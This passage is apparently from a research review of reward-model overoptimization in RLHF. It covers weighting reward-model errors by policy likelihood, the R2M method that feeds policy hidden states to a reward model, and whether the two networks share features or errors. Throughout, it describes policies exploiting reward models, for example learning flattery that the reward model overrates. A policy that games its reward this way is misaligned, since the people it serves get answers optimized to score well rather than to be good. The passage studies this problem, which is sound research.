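Each *y*_i is an answer known to be worse than a reference answer. The error ε(*y*_i) is the amount by which the reward model scores it above the reference, or zero if it doesn't. Suppose the reference scores 2. One bad answer scores 3, and the policy produces it 10% of the time. Another scores 5, but the policy produces it once in a million attempts. The first contributes 0.1 to the sum and the second only 0.000003, so a moderate error on a likely answer adds far more to the sum than a large error on a very unlikely one.

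In practice, Lu and colleagues used 30 bad answers per prompt and replaced the policy's probability for each with its average log-probability per token, so that long answers would not get less weight. This makes the measure negative, and low values mark the worst prompts. They tried three sources of bad answers. Answers that GPT-4 wrote to be worse than the reference gave the best results, followed by good answers to similar but different questions. Answers altered by an automated attack on the reward model gave the worst results. The reward model reliably scored these too high, but the policy was very unlikely to generate them, with an average log-probability between −9 and −10, compared with about −2 to −3 for the other two kinds.

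Removing the worst 20% of prompts before RL improved performance by 4.5%, while removing a random 20% made no significant difference. In another experiment, keeping those prompts and using them to create extra training examples for both models worked 4% better than standard augmentation and about as well as creating extra examples for every prompt.

This metric measures the reward model's errors and gives more weight to those the policy is likely to encounter. Despite its name, it doesn't compare the two networks' features. Distribution shift could explain the results equally well, since the reward model learned from one set of answers and had to score another. The policies and reward models also came from the same base model, which did not prevent the 40% mismatch with people.

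### Giving the reward model the policy's hidden states

In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) present R2M, a method that gives the reward model the policy's hidden states as well as the text of the answer.

Researchers noticed signs of overoptimization in a policy's hidden states. They sorted the policy's answers by hand into normal ones and ones that exploited the reward, then compared the hidden states on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The average similarity was 0.75 among normal answers and 0.67 among exploitative ones, but only 0.45 between the two groups. This is one of the few direct measurements of features in this area, but it covers only the policy's features and doesn't show whether the reward model's features also separate the two groups.

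Each training step of R2M works as follows:

1. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, and the system saves the policy's last-layer hidden state *h*_t for every token *t*.
2. The reward model's trunk reads the prompt and the answer and produces its usual final hidden state, *H*.
3. A cross-attention module, which lets one network draw on another's hidden states, compares *H* with each *h*_t. It gives each token a weight *a*_t, with larger weights for better matches, and computes a new state Ĥ = *W*_o Σ *a*_t *W*_v *h*_t. The learned matrices *W*_v and *W*_o convert the policy's features into a form that the reward model's head can use.
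4. The system mixes the two states as ω*H* + (1 − ω)Ĥ. The weight ω starts near 1 and falls to 0.6 or 0.7, so the policy's states gradually gain influence.
5. The head turns the mixture into a score, and an RL method such as RLOO or GRPO updates the policy.
6. The system takes the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt, treats them as chosen and rejected, and trains the reward model on these pairs. Only the cross-attention module and the head change, and the trunk stays frozen.

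The loss in the last step combines the usual Bradley-Terry loss with a term that favors making one answer's score stand out from the others. The third step resembles the ontology translations that Lang and Forré propose, except that it maps one network's features to another network's instead of to a person's.

Huang and colleagues tested conversation on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with reference answers. They tested summaries of Reddit posts on the TL;DR dataset, with GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives win rates:

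| Policy and test | Before RL | RLOO | RLOO with R2M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, AlpacaEval 2 | 15.8% | 26.0% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 22.6% | 30.2% | 38.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B, TL;DR | 42.3% | 75.3% | 81.6% |

R2M therefore added 5.2 and 8.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 6.3 points on TL;DR. After an adjustment for answer length, the AlpacaEval gains were 2.9 and 6.1 points. Removing parts of the method from the Llama 3 runs gives some idea of where the gain came from:

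| Reward model used with RLOO | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.2% |
| Ordinary, with more training on labeled comparisons | 32.2% |
| Updated head, no policy states | 31.8% |
| Policy states, no updates | 27.4% |
| Random noise in place of policy states | 26.4% |
| Full R2M | 38.2% |

The policy's hidden states evidently contained useful information, and the reward model needed training to use it. But these tests don't show that it helps to use hidden states from this particular policy as it changes. A frozen copy of the starting policy, or an unrelated language model reading the same text, would also have supplied a second set of features and might have helped as much.

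The paper also gives a theorem that bounds an ordinary reward model's error by *C* plus a term for distribution shift, and R2M's error by √(1 − γ) · *C* plus the same term. Here γ measures how closely the combined hidden state points in the same direction as an ideal one that reflects what people truly prefer. If γ is 0.5, the first term shrinks by about 29%. But a lower upper bound doesn't guarantee a lower error. The theorem also assumes that γ is above zero, so it presupposes what is in doubt, that the policy's features already point toward what people want.

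### Learning from its own scores

R2M's updates add no information about human values, because the reward model's own scores decide which answer counts as chosen. If the reward model overrates flattery, the most flattering answer will tend to score highest, and the update will teach the model to favor whatever distinguishes that answer from the lowest-scoring one. The correction that Ackermann and colleagues propose avoids this flaw because it only reweights the original labeled comparisons, so the reward model's mistakes never become its training labels.

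On 1,024 test comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset of labeled preferences, the accuracy of R2M's reward model rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with the Qwen policy and to 78.6% with the Llama policy. This improvement is compatible with the reward model learning from its own scores, because the policy already had features from earlier training that help predict which answers people prefer. If the reward model's labels are right more often than not, the new module can learn from them which of those features to use, and may then correct some of the mistakes in the labels. But everything it learns this way was already present in the policy or the reward model. If both treat flattery as a sign of quality, further updates won't reveal the error.

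R2M also makes the learned utility harder to separate from the policy. Its reward model has to run the policy to score an answer in the normal way, and the same answer can get a different score after the policy changes. Developers therefore have to take the policy into account when they read or replace this score.

### Is this a pointers problem?

If missing correspondences between features caused these results, networks that differ more should work together less well. The evidence is mixed. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct share a base model, yet pairing them in PPO failed. Huang and colleagues used a Llama-based reward model to train a Qwen policy, and the policy's win rate rose from 15.8% to 26.0% even without R2M. The two studies used different RL methods and tests, but the Qwen policy did learn from a reward model to which it was less closely related.

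Other work suggests that much of the information a reward model needs is already available in other networks. *Right Makes Might* (2026) cites a finding that a linear probe on a language model's hidden states can predict reward nearly as well as a full reward model. Where this holds, the difficulty may instead be that a single score conveys little of the information behind it. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (2026) takes this view and uses the reward model's hidden states, as well as its score, to guide the policy's updates.

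The spread of scores is a more plausible explanation for the results of Malik and colleagues than for R2M's gains. R2M trains the highest and lowest scores to move apart, which could speed up learning even if the reward model's judgment didn't improve. But R2M also added 5.3 and 6.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 when Huang and colleagues used GRPO, which rescales each group's scores and so removes most of the effect of spread. Under RLOO, updating only the head with the same kind of loss added just 1.6 points to the Llama policy's win rate.

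Distribution shift doesn't fully explain R2M's gains either, because accuracy also improved on a fixed set of comparisons. The gains most likely came from giving the reward model a second network's features. This supports the idea that the reward model's own features were missing something, but not the idea that only the policy could supply it.

A better test would begin with the lineage result in *RewardBench 2*. Researchers would train two reward models on the same comparisons, one from Tulu and one from Llama Instruct, and use each to train the Tulu policy on tasks with checkable answers. They would use RLOO, so that no critic could affect the outcome. If the Llama-based reward model still trained a worse policy, they would try these changes in turn:

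| Change to both reward models | Explanation supported if the gap closes |
|---|---|
| Give each group of answers the same set of scores, assigned by rank | Spread or scale |
| Also retrain the heads on correct labels for the current policy's answers | Distribution shift, with adequate features |
| Also add hidden states from an unrelated language model, using the same labels | Missing features that many networks have |
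| Add the policy's hidden states instead of the unrelated model's | Missing features specific to the policy |

The first change keeps each reward model's ranking but gives all the models the same spread, and the second leaves the trunks frozen. The last two distinguish a general lack of information from a mismatch with this policy. Only the last result would clearly support the view that the policy and the reward model must share features.

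Researchers could also look directly for distinctions that one network represents and the other doesn't. In the example of invented sources, they would check whether the policy's hidden states separate real sources from invented ones while the reward model's don't. They would then count invented sources before and after training. If the count increased, but the increase disappeared when they gave the reward model the missing feature, that would be strong evidence that the mismatch had caused the increase.

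### When both networks make the same mistake

A drawback of matching the two networks is that they can share the same errors. Suppose a base model has learned, falsely, that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. A policy built from it repeats the claim, and a reward model built from it gives that answer a high score. Because the two networks agree, measuring the mismatch between them would not reveal the error.

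Malik and colleagues found a related bias when they had reward models rank eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models tended to rank answers from their own base model, or from its lineage, higher than other reward models did. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it remained when they separated the reward models by training data. Reward models can also inherit value biases from their base models, so a reward model and a policy of the same lineage may share these biases as well as factual errors.

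Shared errors can't explain most of the advantage of matching the policy's and reward model's lineages in PPO. Most of the tests in that experiment have definite answers, and a policy that had only learned to score well with a similar reward model would not have improved on them. But these tests don't show whether a matched reward model is better on questions without definite answers or just more similar to the policy.

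Some researchers choose the policy and its evaluators from different model families for this reason. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) uses a Qwen policy, a Gemma model to evaluate features of its answers and a Gemini model as the final judge. The paper says that this reduces self-preference and circularity but doesn't eliminate the judge's preferences about style. Gemma and Gemini both come from Google, so they may share some errors.

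Developers could train with a reward model from the policy's lineage and then check the results with one from another lineage. This check would catch the Great Wall myth only if the second reward model had not learned it too. Otherwise, developers would need a source outside both networks, such as people who had looked up the answer.
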